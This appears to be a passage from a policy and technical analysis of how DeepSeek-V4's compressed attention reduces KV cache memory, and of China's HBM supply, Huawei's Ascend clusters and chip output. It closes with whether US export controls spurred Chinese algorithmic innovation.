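The last column is hypothetical, since V3 and Llama accept only about 128,000 tokens. Llama's cache is 7.3 times as large as V3's. Latent attention accounts for a factor of 3.6, and the rest comes from V3 having about half as many layers.

Developers can also use simpler methods, such as keeping only the most recent tokens in the cache, which makes the model worse at handling long texts, or storing each number in fewer bits. Zhao and colleagues justify all this work by the general shortage of memory. They say language models' memory needs grow by more than 1,000% per year, while the capacity of fast memory such as HBM usually grows by less than 50%.

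### How V4 compresses groups of tokens

Latent attention makes each cache entry smaller, but V3 still stores one entry per token in every layer. V4 merges the entries of several tokens into one. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model that interleaves two kinds of layers. Compressed sparse attention merges the entries of small groups of tokens and then reads only some of the merged entries. Heavily compressed attention merges much larger groups and reads every merged entry.

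For compressed sparse attention, the model first computes an entry for each token, which is a list of numbers, and an equally long list of weights. At each position, it converts the tokens' weights into shares that add up to one and uses them to average the tokens' numbers. If two tokens have the numbers 4 and 8 at some position, with shares of 75% and 25%, the merged entry gets 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. The shares can differ between positions, so a merged entry can take some of its numbers mainly from one token and the rest mainly from another.

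With groups of m tokens, each merged entry draws on 2m tokens, those in its own group and those in the group before it. This overlap keeps group boundaries from cutting off related tokens from each other. The model still stores only one entry per group, so the number of entries falls by a factor of m.

The model then has to decide which merged entries to read. A small component called the lightning indexer keeps its own short key, k, for each merged entry. For the new token it computes several short queries, q, and a weight, w, for each of them. The score of an entry is

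score = sum over all queries of w × max(0, q · k)

where q · k is large when the query and the key are similar. The model keeps the entries with the highest scores and applies full attention only to those. The indexer has to score every merged entry, but its calculations are cheap because it works with 4-bit numbers.

Heavily compressed attention uses the same kind of weighted average on far larger groups, without overlap. This leaves so few entries that the model can read them all without an indexer. To use invented numbers, if the other kind of layer merges 4 tokens at a time and selects 1,000 entries, it stores 250,000 entries for a text of a million tokens and reads 1,000 of them in full. A heavily compressed layer that merges 100 tokens at a time stores only 10,000 entries for the same text and reads them all.

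Both kinds of layer also keep uncompressed entries for a small window of recent tokens. A token can attend to merged entries only from completed groups, so without the window it could not attend to earlier tokens in its own group. Recent tokens also tend to matter most for predicting the next one.

Compressing entries reduces both how much the chip must store and how much it must read for each token. Selecting entries reduces only how much it must read, which eases the demand on memory bandwidth. The chip must still store the entries it skips, because the next token may need them.

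V4 saves memory in two other ways. Each merged entry serves as both key and value for all heads, and most of its numbers take up 8 bits instead of 16. In an entry of 512 numbers, the 64 that encode position stay at 16 bits and the other 448 use 8, so the entry takes 576 bytes instead of 1,024.

DeepSeek estimates that with a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the KV cache that V3.2 needs, and the smaller V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. V3.2 already selected which tokens to read, so most of the cache reduction comes from merging entries. V4's cache is about 2% as large as that of a common design, used by Llama and Qwen, with eight sets of keys and values.

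These savings are specific to long texts. On short texts, attention takes up little of the computation, and V4-Pro probably needs more computation per token than V3.2 because it uses 49 billion parameters for each token instead of 37 billion.

The compression does not seem to have ruined the model's handling of long documents. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro beats Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with texts of up to a million tokens. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show how much the compression reduces accuracy.

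### One user's million-token session

The percentages allow two rough estimates of the size of V4-Pro's cache for a million tokens. If V3.2's cache is as large as V3's, it takes 70 GB, and V4-Pro's takes a tenth of that, or 7 GB. The other estimate starts from the common design, which stores 2,048 two-byte numbers, or 4,096 bytes, per token in every layer. V4-Pro stores two percent of this, or 82 bytes, so if it has about as many layers as V3, its cache takes about 5 GB.

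V3's cache for one such session would nearly fill an H800's 80 GB of memory, while V4-Pro's would take up less than a tenth of it. The H800 would also read the smaller cache faster, needing at most about two milliseconds per new token for V4-Pro's 7 GB, compared with 21 milliseconds for V3's 70 GB.

The chips also have to hold the model's parameters, which take up 671 GB for V3 and at least 800 GB for V4-Pro. DeepSeek stores most of V4's parameters at 4 bits, so the 284 billion in V4-Flash need at least 142 GB. Adding the larger estimate of the cache gives the approximate minimum for a single copy of each model:

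| Million-token sessions at once | V3 | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 741 GB | 807 GB | 147 GB |
| 10 | 1,371 GB | 870 GB | 191 GB |
| 100 | 7,671 GB | 1,500 GB | 632 GB |

For a single session, V4-Pro needs more memory than V3 because its parameters add more than its smaller cache saves. With a hundred sessions, it needs a fifth as much as V3. The advantage therefore depends on many people working with very long texts at the same time. If a hundred users each have a conversation of 10,000 tokens, V3 needs about 741 GB in all, and V4-Pro's parameters alone take up more than that.

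For operators who serve many long sessions, compression can more than make up for a severe shortage of memory. With 10,000 GB, V3 could hold about 133 sessions of a million tokens each. With half as much memory, V4-Pro could hold about 600. Computing speed might then become the limit, because the cache has shrunk tenfold but the computation per token has fallen less than fourfold. Serving ten times as many users at the same speed would take 2.7 times as much arithmetic. The chips may well have enough spare capacity, since Liu found that most of the H20's arithmetic capacity was idle during text generation.

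V4-Flash weakens the argument that software cannot reduce the memory needed for parameters. Compressing the cache does not shrink the parameters, but DeepSeek also stored them in fewer bits and got more capability from each one. In the company's internal tests, the base version of V4-Flash, before post-training, outperformed that of V3.2 on most benchmarks. An operator satisfied with V3.2's ability can now get roughly the same with about a fifth of the memory for parameters. If the United States wants to prevent China from having a particular capability, this reduction is more worrying than the smaller cache, because it also helps with short texts.

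### Where the saved memory went

DeepSeek used much of the memory it saved to handle longer texts. V3 accepts about 128,000 tokens, and its cache at that length takes 9 GB. V4-Pro accepts a million tokens, and its cache at that length takes 5 to 7 GB. The longest session therefore still needs more than half as much memory as before, but it can cover nearly eight times as much text.

The same happened with the parameters. Storing most of them at 4 bits instead of 8 nearly halves the memory for a given model, but V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters as V3, so they take at least 19% more memory. V4-Pro also trained on 33 trillion tokens, compared with V3's 14.8 trillion, and uses more parameters for each token. Its pre-training took about three times as much arithmetic, excluding attention.

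DeepSeek had good reasons to use its savings this way. An AI agent that works on a task for hours may have to keep a large body of code or its own earlier steps in context, and reasoning models write long answers. Both fill the cache quickly. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that the maximum length of text models can handle grows thirtyfold per year. At that rate, longer texts would use up a tenfold saving in about eight months. The estimate overstates the growth in ordinary demand, because most users don't need the longest possible text, but it suggests why better compression has not left developers with spare memory.

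Using the saved memory for harder work still benefits DeepSeek and its users, who get more from each gigabyte, so the compression helped even though the demand for memory did not fall. But a developer with twice as much HBM could use the same methods to serve more users or run a larger model, so a limit on memory still holds Chinese companies back somewhat.

### What compression cannot replace

Compression helps less in pre-training, which does not build up a KV cache token by token. If the parameters, gradients and optimizer's running averages take ten bytes per parameter, a plausible but assumed figure, V4-Pro needs 16,000 GB to hold them. That would fill the memory of 200 H800s before they stored any intermediate results. V4's shorter attention lists reduce some of those intermediate results, and its smaller cache helps later in training, when a reasoning model generates many attempts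 at a problem, but neither reduces the 16,000 GB.

DeepSeek-V4 makes each accelerator more useful for long texts, but software cannot supply the high-bandwidth memory stacks needed to build new ones. At eight stacks per accelerator, a million stacks are enough for only 125,000 accelerators, whichever model they later run.

Compression might also encourage designers to put less HBM on each chip. With four stacks per chip instead of eight, the same million stacks would supply 250,000 accelerators instead of 125,000. This would double total computing speed, which helps with training and with reading prompts, but leave total memory and memory bandwidth unchanged. Operators would have to spread each model over more chips, and more tokens would cross the links between them. The balance condition derived earlier implies that V4 can tolerate somewhat slower links than V3, so such a design might work.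 It would still require twice as many processors, which are also scarce in China.

The December 2024 rule therefore still constrains China, though less for serving long texts than officials could have expected when they wrote it. The smaller cache raises accelerator utilisation, but the rule also limits how many accelerators China can build.

### China's supply of HBM

Chinese companies had time to stockpile high-bandwidth memory before the rule applied, but the size of their stockpiles is uncertain. The restriction should have more effect as accelerator production uses them up.

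China's best hope for a domestic replacement is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), its leading DRAM maker. CXMT began producing HBM3E in small quantities in August 2026, which The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* described as a step that could ease a key constraint on Chinese AI processors. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this stage risk production, in which a manufacturer makes chips before fully proving its process, and says mass production is possible in 2027. EconoTimes's *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* reports that CXMT sent samples in October to two Chinese AI chip designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head.

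Most of the HBM3E that CXMT makes is unusable. *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (ServerNews, 2026), citing Reuters, puts the usable share at a little over 20%, while *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) puts it at 20% to 30%. SK hynix achieves roughly 70%, according to EconoTimes. CXMT therefore has to start about 2.3 to 3.5 times as many stacks as SK hynix for each usable one.

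HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), a short Hungarian summary of the Reuters report, gives figures of 30% for making the memory chips and 70% for the later steps, which include stacking. If these are the success rates of successive stages, the combined yield is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%, which fits the other reports, and CXMT would be losing more in making the chips than in stacking them. According to the article, the product also performs more like HBM3, the previous generation, so even the good stacks may not match foreign HBM3E.

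CXMT's decision to go ahead with such poor yields is a sign of how badly China needs the memory. Hess links the decision to the domestic shortage and to the restrictions on importing manufacturing equipment. The failed stacks also use up production capacity that could go to ordinary DRAM. In 2026, Apple sought permission from the US government to buy memory from CXMT, but Yang (2026), in *Trump weighs Apple China chip deal as CXMT runs full*, doubted that CXMT had enough capacity to supply Apple.

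Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that by late November no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing HBM in volume. The Chinese memory industry's record year came from other products. However, Huawei ships accelerators with HBM under its own name and has not said who makes the memory, so CXMT's output alone may understate how much HBM Chinese chip makers can get.

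HBM can also enter China inside finished accelerators, potentially in much larger quantities. Del Sozzo and colleagues mention reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. At 141 GB each, two million would contain 282 million GB of HBM, equal to almost 12 million stacks of 24 GB. These orders may not all be filled, but sales on anything like that scale would bring in far more memory than CXMT can make at present. Because the memory would come attached to Nvidia's processors, it would help Chinese companies that run AI models but wouldn't help Chinese chip makers build their own accelerators.

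In November 2026 the United States was reportedly considering further restrictions on sales to China of both AI memory and chip-making equipment, according to a Bloomberg caption in the Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026). Since the 2024 rule already covers practically all HBM sold separately, new limits on memory would presumably have to close enforcement gaps or cover other products. Limits on equipment could do more damage to CXMT, which needs both better yields and more capacity. The experts in the article, an AFP story, expect tighter restrictions to reduce China's access to chips in the short term and to give Beijing more reason to develop its own.

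## Huawei's clusters: more chips and more links in place of faster chips

A company with weak accelerators can also connect more of them, if it can build links fast enough for the whole group to work on one model. Huawei, the telecommunications company that designs China's leading AI chips, took this approach with CloudMatrix384, which joins 384 of its Ascend 910 chips in one high-speed network. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* and report how fast it ran DeepSeek's R1. They work for Huawei and for SiliconFlow, which helped write the software, so all the measurements come from companies with a stake in the result.

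### One network for 384 chips

CloudMatrix384 consists of 48 servers with eight Ascend chips each, plus four racks that hold only switches. Each server has seven switch chips, each with 16 links to a second tier of 112 switch chips. Every second-tier chip has 48 ports, one for each server. The network is therefore non-blocking, meaning a server can send data out as fast as its chips can produce it. Zuo and colleagues say bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than bandwidth within a server.

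According to Epoch AI, each Ascend 910C in CloudMatrix384 can send about 400 GB/s to the other chips in the system. On the H800, by contrast, links slow from 200 GB/s inside a server to 50 GB/s between servers. Each chip in Nvidia's NVL72 can send 900 GB/s, but only among 72 chips.

The Ascend's links are also fast relative to its arithmetic. The ratios that Zuo and colleagues report imply a peak of about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. By the balance condition derived earlier, a chip that fast needs about 370 GB/s to hide V3's expert traffic behind the experts' computation. The 910C's nominal bandwidth just meets this requirement, while the H800 falls far short of the 483 GB/s it needs.

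Real transfers were slower. Each Ascend 910 contains two processor dies, and each die has 196 GB/s of link bandwidth, about half of the chip's total. When 256 dies exchanged tokens, each reached 54 GB/s on the way to the experts and 103 GB/s on the way back. DeepSeek's software on H800s reached about 40 GB/s in both directions. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that their software loses bandwidth as more dies take part.

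Chips in CloudMatrix384 spend less time waiting for data, so overlapping communication with computation helps less. Processing two batches in alternation raised the system's output by 6% to 9%, compared with a reported 35% on H100s. Fast links and clever scheduling are partly substitutes, so a company that can build fast links needs less of the scheduling. Huawei's engineers began the design before mixture-of-experts models became common, so it was not a response to DeepSeek.

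### DeepSeek-R1 on Ascend chips

DeepSeek trained R1 with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the Ascend 910 does not support, so Huawei's engineers first had to convert the model to 8-bit integers. The converted model's scores on 16 benchmarks stayed close to those of DeepSeek's own service. On MMLU, for example, it scored 90.8 against 91.1.

They then divided 256 of the 384 chips between the two stages of serving. Six groups of 16 chips processed prompts, and the other 160 chips generated text. Those 160 chips have 320 dies, enough to give every expert its own die. Ordinary experts were on 256 of the dies, copies of the shared expert on 32, and duplicates of ordinary experts, added to spread the load, on the remaining 32. In DeepSeek's H800 deployment, each of 144 chips held two ordinary experts and the shared one. The servers' ordinary memory formed a common pool for KV caches from earlier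 requests, which any chip could read over the fast network.

The test used prompts of 4,096 tokens. During generation, each chip handled 96 requests at a time and produced a token for each of them every 49.4 milliseconds. Zuo and colleagues set their results beside published figures for Nvidia chips, including some for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models:

| System | Prompt tokens per second per chip | Generated tokens per second per chip |
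|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek on H800, average in real use | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| DeepSeek on H800, controlled test | 7,839 | 2,325 |
| SGLang on H100 | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| CloudMatrix384 | 5,655 | 1,943 |

The paper's summary gives a higher prompt speed of 6,688 tokens per second, but this projection assumes a perfectly even load across the experts.

CloudMatrix384 beats DeepSeek's averages from real use, which include uneven traffic and prompts of all lengths. DeepSeek's controlled test is a fairer comparison, and in it the Ascend chip is 28% slower at reading prompts and 16% slower at generating text. This comparison is still rough, because DeepSeek's test may have had a nearly ideal load across experts, and it handled 128 requests per chip during generation, which tends to raise output.

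Zuo and colleagues emphasise output per unit of computing speed, on which the Ascend 910C leads the H800 by 1.29 to 1.17 in text generation. That measure favours a chip with less computing speed, because text generation depends heavily on memory bandwidth. The two chips have nearly equal bandwidth, at 3.2 TB/s for the 910C and 3.35 TB/s for the H800. Per TB/s of bandwidth, the 910C generated about 610 tokens per second and the H800 about 690.

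Generating answers faster requires many more chips. To produce a token every 15 milliseconds for each request, an Ascend chip could handle only eight requests at a time, and its output fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens per second. An operator that wanted this speed for all its users would need 3.6 times as many chips.

### The price in chips and electricity

An Ascend 910C uses a lot of silicon for this performance. Epoch AI estimates that its two dies are about 665 square millimetres each, or 1,330 in total. The H800 has a single die, which cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres.

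Huawei needs more chips to match each of Nvidia's current ones. In a leaked conversation with investors in July 2026, Liang Wenfeng reportedly said that DeepSeek had access to about 16,000 Huawei accelerators and counted four of them as one Nvidia chip. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for serving models. It estimates that Nvidia's GB300 generates text about three times as fast as the Ascend 950DT, the stronger version of Huawei's 2026 chip. For training, it puts the ratio at between eight and ten to one.

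Cunningham also estimates that 16,000 chips would make up about 42 CloudMatrix384 systems and draw 23 megawatts. That is roughly 550 kilowatts per system, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip including its share of the other equipment. He estimates that the 910C uses about three times as much energy per token as the 950DT, which roughly matches the GB300 on this measure. These figures come from a model of the hardware, so they are less certain than measurements.

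China can probably supply the electricity more easily than the chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 defence of the export controls, McGuire counts power generation among the areas where China equals or surpasses the United States.

### Moving software from Nvidia to Huawei

*DeepSeek-V4* reports tests of V4's fused kernel on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The tests show that overlapping expert traffic with computation does not depend on Nvidia's hardware, although engineers still have to write and tune the code for each platform.

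With enough work, software can use nearly the same share of an Ascend chip's capacity as of an Nvidia chip's. In the attention calculation, Huawei's hand-tuned routine used 65.4% of an Ascend die's computing speed, against 66.7% for DeepSeek's routine on an Nvidia H800. When memory was the bottleneck, the two used 84.1% and 89.6% of the available bandwidth. Huawei had good reason to perfect these individual routines, but a developer with a new model design cannot expect similar ones to be ready.

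Running a finished model on Chinese chips is easier than training one on them. Kumar and Sahu write in *From Chips to LLMs* that eight Chinese chip makers had adapted V4 to their hardware by the day of its release. Training software must also compute corrections to the model, keep thousands of chips synchronized for weeks and recover when one fails. Epoch AI says that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia.

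### Which models Huawei's chips have trained

Huawei's Pangu Ultra models are the clearest case. Zuo and colleagues describe a mixture-of-experts version with 718 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active for each token. Cunningham cites Huawei's report of 30% utilisation in a Pangu Ultra run on roughly 6,000 Ascend processors. This evidence comes from the company that sells the chips, but the utilisation figure is specific and unflattering. DeepSeek's utilisation on H800s was 38.9% by the stricter count.

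LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, is a larger model, but its link to Huawei is less certain. Meituan says it trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. It doesn't name them but says they had less memory than an H800. That rules out Huawei's 910C, which has 128 GB, and its 950 series, which has at least 112 GB. Cunningham infers that Meituan used the older Ascend 910B, which has 64 GB, or a comparable chip from another Chinese maker.

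About 48 billion of LongCat's parameters are active per token, and Meituan reports more than 35 trillion training tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the run took about 10²⁵ operations, roughly as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training. Cunningham considers the account technically plausible and estimates that the run took about 33 days. Meituan has not published the run's duration or utilisation, and outsiders cannot verify its statement that training finished without a rollback. If the account is accurate, Chinese chips can complete a very large pre-training run, although the model scores below the leading systems in independent tests.

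It is still unclear which parts of DeepSeek-V4's training ran on Huawei's Ascend chips. Cunningham cites a Reuters report that they were used for some of the training, but Huawei did not say which stage. Kumar and Sahu cite sources suggesting a mixture of H800s and Ascend 910Cs. The stage matters because much of post-training consists of generating and scoring answers, which suits Ascend chips far better than pre-training does. No public evidence shows that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on them.

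By late 2026, Huawei had trained large models on its own chips, and Meituan had probably trained one on them too. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. He estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days to pre-train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The same number of GB300s could theoretically do it in five days.

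### How many chips Huawei can make

Two estimates compare Huawei's total output of computing speed with Nvidia's:

| Estimate | Huawei chips, 2025 | Huawei chips, 2026 | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027 |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 800,000 | 1.5 million | under 4% in 2026 |
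| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | no figure | 240,000 | about 0.5% in 2026, 1% in 2028 |

The earlier figures of 5.3% for 2025 and 2.2% for 2027 are close to McGuire's high case. A ratio of more than 25 to 1 also circulated in November 2026, for example in *AI* (Parekh 2026). It is probably Epoch AI's estimate again, since the institute's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye 2026) had given a ratio of roughly 25 to 1 in September.

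Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 but as many as 1.6 million dies. Each 910C needs two dies, so 1.6 million are enough for at most 800,000 chips. Finished chips also differ in speed. The 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a third fewer than the 910C, so the number of chips can grow faster than their total computing speed.

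Assumptions about memory make the biggest difference. Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips for 2026 depend on several supplies:

| Chips | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026 and calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. Excluding both the foreign HBM and the 950PR gives a share of about 0.5%.

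Huawei may well have made more chips than outsiders thought at the time. McGuire assumed 800,000 for 2025, a deliberately high figure that was twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI later arrived at the same number, though its total includes some of the weaker 910Bs. Even at that number, Huawei's output is only a few per cent of Nvidia's.

Software helps make the 950PR useful. Its memory delivers 1.6 TB/s, half the 910C's bandwidth, so it is poor at generating text. But an operator that separates the two stages of serving, as Huawei did with R1, can use the 950PR to process prompts, where arithmetic speed matters more than memory bandwidth. Half of Huawei's estimated output for 2026 therefore avoids the HBM shortage, and these chips supply more than 40% of that output's total computing speed. Here adaptation has directly increased the number of chips a company can usefully build, whereas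 compressing the KV cache did so only indirectly.

For now, memory seems to limit production of Huawei's Ascend chips more than processor manufacturing does. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and calculated that Ascend production would need at most 20,000. But SMIC is stuck with older equipment, which limits the speed of each chip. Epoch AI expects Huawei's main constraint to start shifting from HBM to chip speed by 2028, as Chinese memory production grows.

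Huawei designed the links in CloudMatrix384 but depended on foreign companies for much of the hardware they connect. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK hynix inside the cluster's 910C chips. McGuire says TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024.

### The protected home market

Critics of the controls reply that a count of today's chips leaves out the controls' longer-term effect. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says in the Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) that his company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. HardverFokusz's *Huawei* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, had announced that Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China. Kumar and Sahu put China's self-sufficiency in AI chips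 at 41% in 2025, up from less than 10% in 2020.

These customers bring in revenue and can also help Huawei improve its software. Epoch AI describes a process in which Chinese developers who have to use Ascend chips could find faults and Huawei could fix them, making the chips easier for the next developer to use. Nvidia built much of its own software lead this way.

Huawei's designs are improving. Somala and Bye say its latest plans aim for a sevenfold gain in performance over two generations, partly through arithmetic with fewer bits. Huawei is also learning to stack processor layers, a technique it calls LogicFolding, which packs more transistors into the same area without newer manufacturing equipment. It reports a 54% gain in density on its first phone chip made this way, but Epoch AI does not expect a stacked Ascend chip until 2030.

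There is less evidence that manufacturing yields are improving. Kumar and Sahu put the share of usable chips from SMIC's 5-nanometre process at about 20%. Huawei has eased the problem by shrinking its dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. In an Epoch AI example, 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect density, about 18% of the larger Ascend dies and 35% of the smaller ones would work. The smaller dies waste less silicon, but each does less arithmetic.

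The argument about the home market is stronger for the 2030s than for 2026. HardverFokusz reports that Huawei cannot yet meet demand, so more customers do not immediately lead to more chips. Self-sufficiency is also measured as a share, so it can rise simply because imports fall. Even if Chinese memory production grows very rapidly, Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12% to 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

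Lifting the controls would not necessarily reopen the Chinese market either. Kumar and Sahu quote the US Commerce Secretary, who said in April 2026 that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China because Beijing would not let companies buy them. McGuire had thought China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. But China has continued to refuse even the H200, a much better chip, which suggests that Beijing is willing to accept a shortage to build up its own industry. If so, Beijing's restrictions protect Huawei from competition, as the US controls do.

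### Why links are easier to replace than chips

Kumar and Sahu argue that narrow interconnect still holds Chinese clusters back, which is true of clusters built from H800s but less so of Huawei's. Huawei's links remain slower per chip than Nvidia's, but the 910C has enough bandwidth for its modest computing speed. From the 910C to the 950, Huawei raised link bandwidth about 2.5 times, to 1 TB/s in each direction, while 8-bit computing speed fell by a third. A manufacturer that cannot make faster processors can still connect them with more switches and optical cables.

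This approach gets harder as clusters grow. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will connect 8,192 chips, too many for a non-blocking network. According to Epoch AI, the terabyte per second is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and distant chips may receive it more slowly because they share parts of the route. Software will have to keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips, much as DeepSeek's did on the H800.

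Even if the network works as planned, each SuperPoD needs 8,192 accelerators. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, including those with smuggled memory, which would be enough for 39 SuperPoDs.

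## Does scarcity produce better algorithms?

When something becomes scarce, inventors have more reason to find ways to use less of it, an effect economists call induced innovation. A shortage of Nvidia chips gives Huawei customers and revenue, and some commentators think it also led Chinese engineers to write better algorithms. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, writes that hardware constraints forced Chinese developers to pioneer efficient methods, and that rivals may find these methods harder to counter than better hardware. He cites DeepSeek's V2 and V3 reports, which describe what its engineers did with the chips they had, and the Brookings commentary, which makes an argument about incentives. None of these sources tests what the same engineers would have done with unrestricted chips.

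A proper test would compare DeepSeek with a second company that had the same engineers, money and published research but could buy as many H100s as it liked. No such company exists. The usual substitute is to compare changes over time in two places:

effect of the controls = change in China's rate of progress − change in the rate elsewhere

The subtraction removes anything that sped up progress everywhere, such as the rush of investment after ChatGPT. But it works only if the controls had no effect outside China. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so a method that scarcity produced would also speed up progress elsewhere and hide part of the effect. The subtraction can also overstate the effect, because a developer that is behind can improve quickly by copying, with or without controls.

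The second problem affects some figures Abiri takes from Stanford University's AI Index. Between January 2024 and February 2025, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. Either induced innovation or copying could explain this.

### When the methods appeared

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and dated each by its first publication. V3 used 17 of them, nine of which were published before October 2022. DeepSeek developed five of the other eight, all in 2024, and the remaining three came from companies in the United States, France and Singapore, where the controls did not apply.

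The main methods have these dates:

| Method | Earlier work elsewhere | DeepSeek's version | What it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Language models from 2017 | January 2024 | Arithmetic |
| Smaller KV cache | Multi-query attention, 2019; grouped-query attention, May 2023 | Latent attention, May 2024 | Memory |
| 8-bit training | June 2022 and October 2023 | December 2024 | Arithmetic, memory and traffic |
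| Pipeline schedules and overlap | November 2018 and November 2023 | DualPipe, December 2024 | Waiting time |

Mixtures of experts and 8-bit arithmetic make training cheaper on any chip, and a smaller cache makes any model cheaper to serve. Sanderson and colleagues report that multi-query attention, in which all attention heads share one set of keys and values, cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8 in its original tests. A Google researcher invented it three years before the first chip controls.

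Overlapping communication with computation is a better candidate for induced innovation, because slow links lengthen the time processors spend waiting for data. However, much of that wait in DeepSeek-V3's case came from InfiniBand, which the controls had not slowed.

Barnett's catalogue lists five contributions from DeepSeek: a new mixture-of-experts design, latent attention, a way to spread tokens evenly among experts, a method of predicting several tokens at once, and tests of a training method in which the model fills in missing passages. None of them responds to slow links in particular. The catalogue does not include DualPipe or the limit of four servers per token.

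The dates are weaker evidence of why DeepSeek adopted the older methods. Scarcity may have pushed it to use existing ideas, such as mixtures of experts and 8-bit training, sooner or more thoroughly than its rivals. That would be an effect of the controls, although a weaker one than leading DeepSeek to invent new algorithms.

### How fast algorithms improve

Efficiency also improves quickly without export controls. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected estimates of algorithmic progress, the factor by which the computation needed for a given capability falls each year:

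| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| All of model development, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.8 years |
| All of model development, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 1 year |
| Pre-training at small scale | 1.5 times | 5.7 years |
| Pre-training at the largest scale | 2.5 times | 2.5 years |

The last two figures come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which now puts the average at large scale for 2012 to 2023 at about 2.1 times per year. At the highest rate in the table, a developer with a tenth of the chips could match its rival's present capability in a year, while at the lowest it would need almost six years. None of these estimates separates Chinese developers from others, so they cannot show whether progress in China sped up after 2022.

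### How much computation a new method needs

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, asked whether a chip shortage would prevent people from inventing such methods. For each innovation, he added up the operations its inventors used on all the models in their paper. He also recorded the total speed of their chips where he could.

These two quantities can differ greatly. The transformer, the basic design of the language models discussed here, took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine, whose eight chips together had less than a tenth of an H100's speed. ZeRO, Microsoft's sharding technique, saves memory by dividing a model's parameters, their corrections and the optimizer's running averages among chips. Testing it took hardly any operations, because it produces the same results as ordinary training and the engineers only had to run it long enough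 to measure its speed. But they did this on hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations.

Barnett then calculated that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if no developer could have used more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. The result is the same if no developer could have used more than eight H100s. He concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries probably already have enough hardware.

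The requirements are rising, though. Among innovations that needed more than negligible computation, the number of operations grew 2.5-fold per year. The speed of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold per year, while the computing speed that a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and, excluding those with negligible computation, 10²⁴ operations. The 2,048 H800s that trained V3 could perform that many operations in about 15 days, so even these requirements would not exclude a company of DeepSeek's size.

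The result for eight H100s is probably too optimistic. Barnett has no hardware figure for 13 of the 36 innovations, and 12 of those 13 are among the 15 that took the most operations. The 13 include all five of DeepSeek's contributions, whose experiments together took about 5.4 × 10²³ operations. At V3's training speed, those experiments would have taken eight H800s more than five years and 2,048 H800s about eight days. DeepSeek could not have done this work under Barnett's strictest cap, but the real controls were never nearly that strict.

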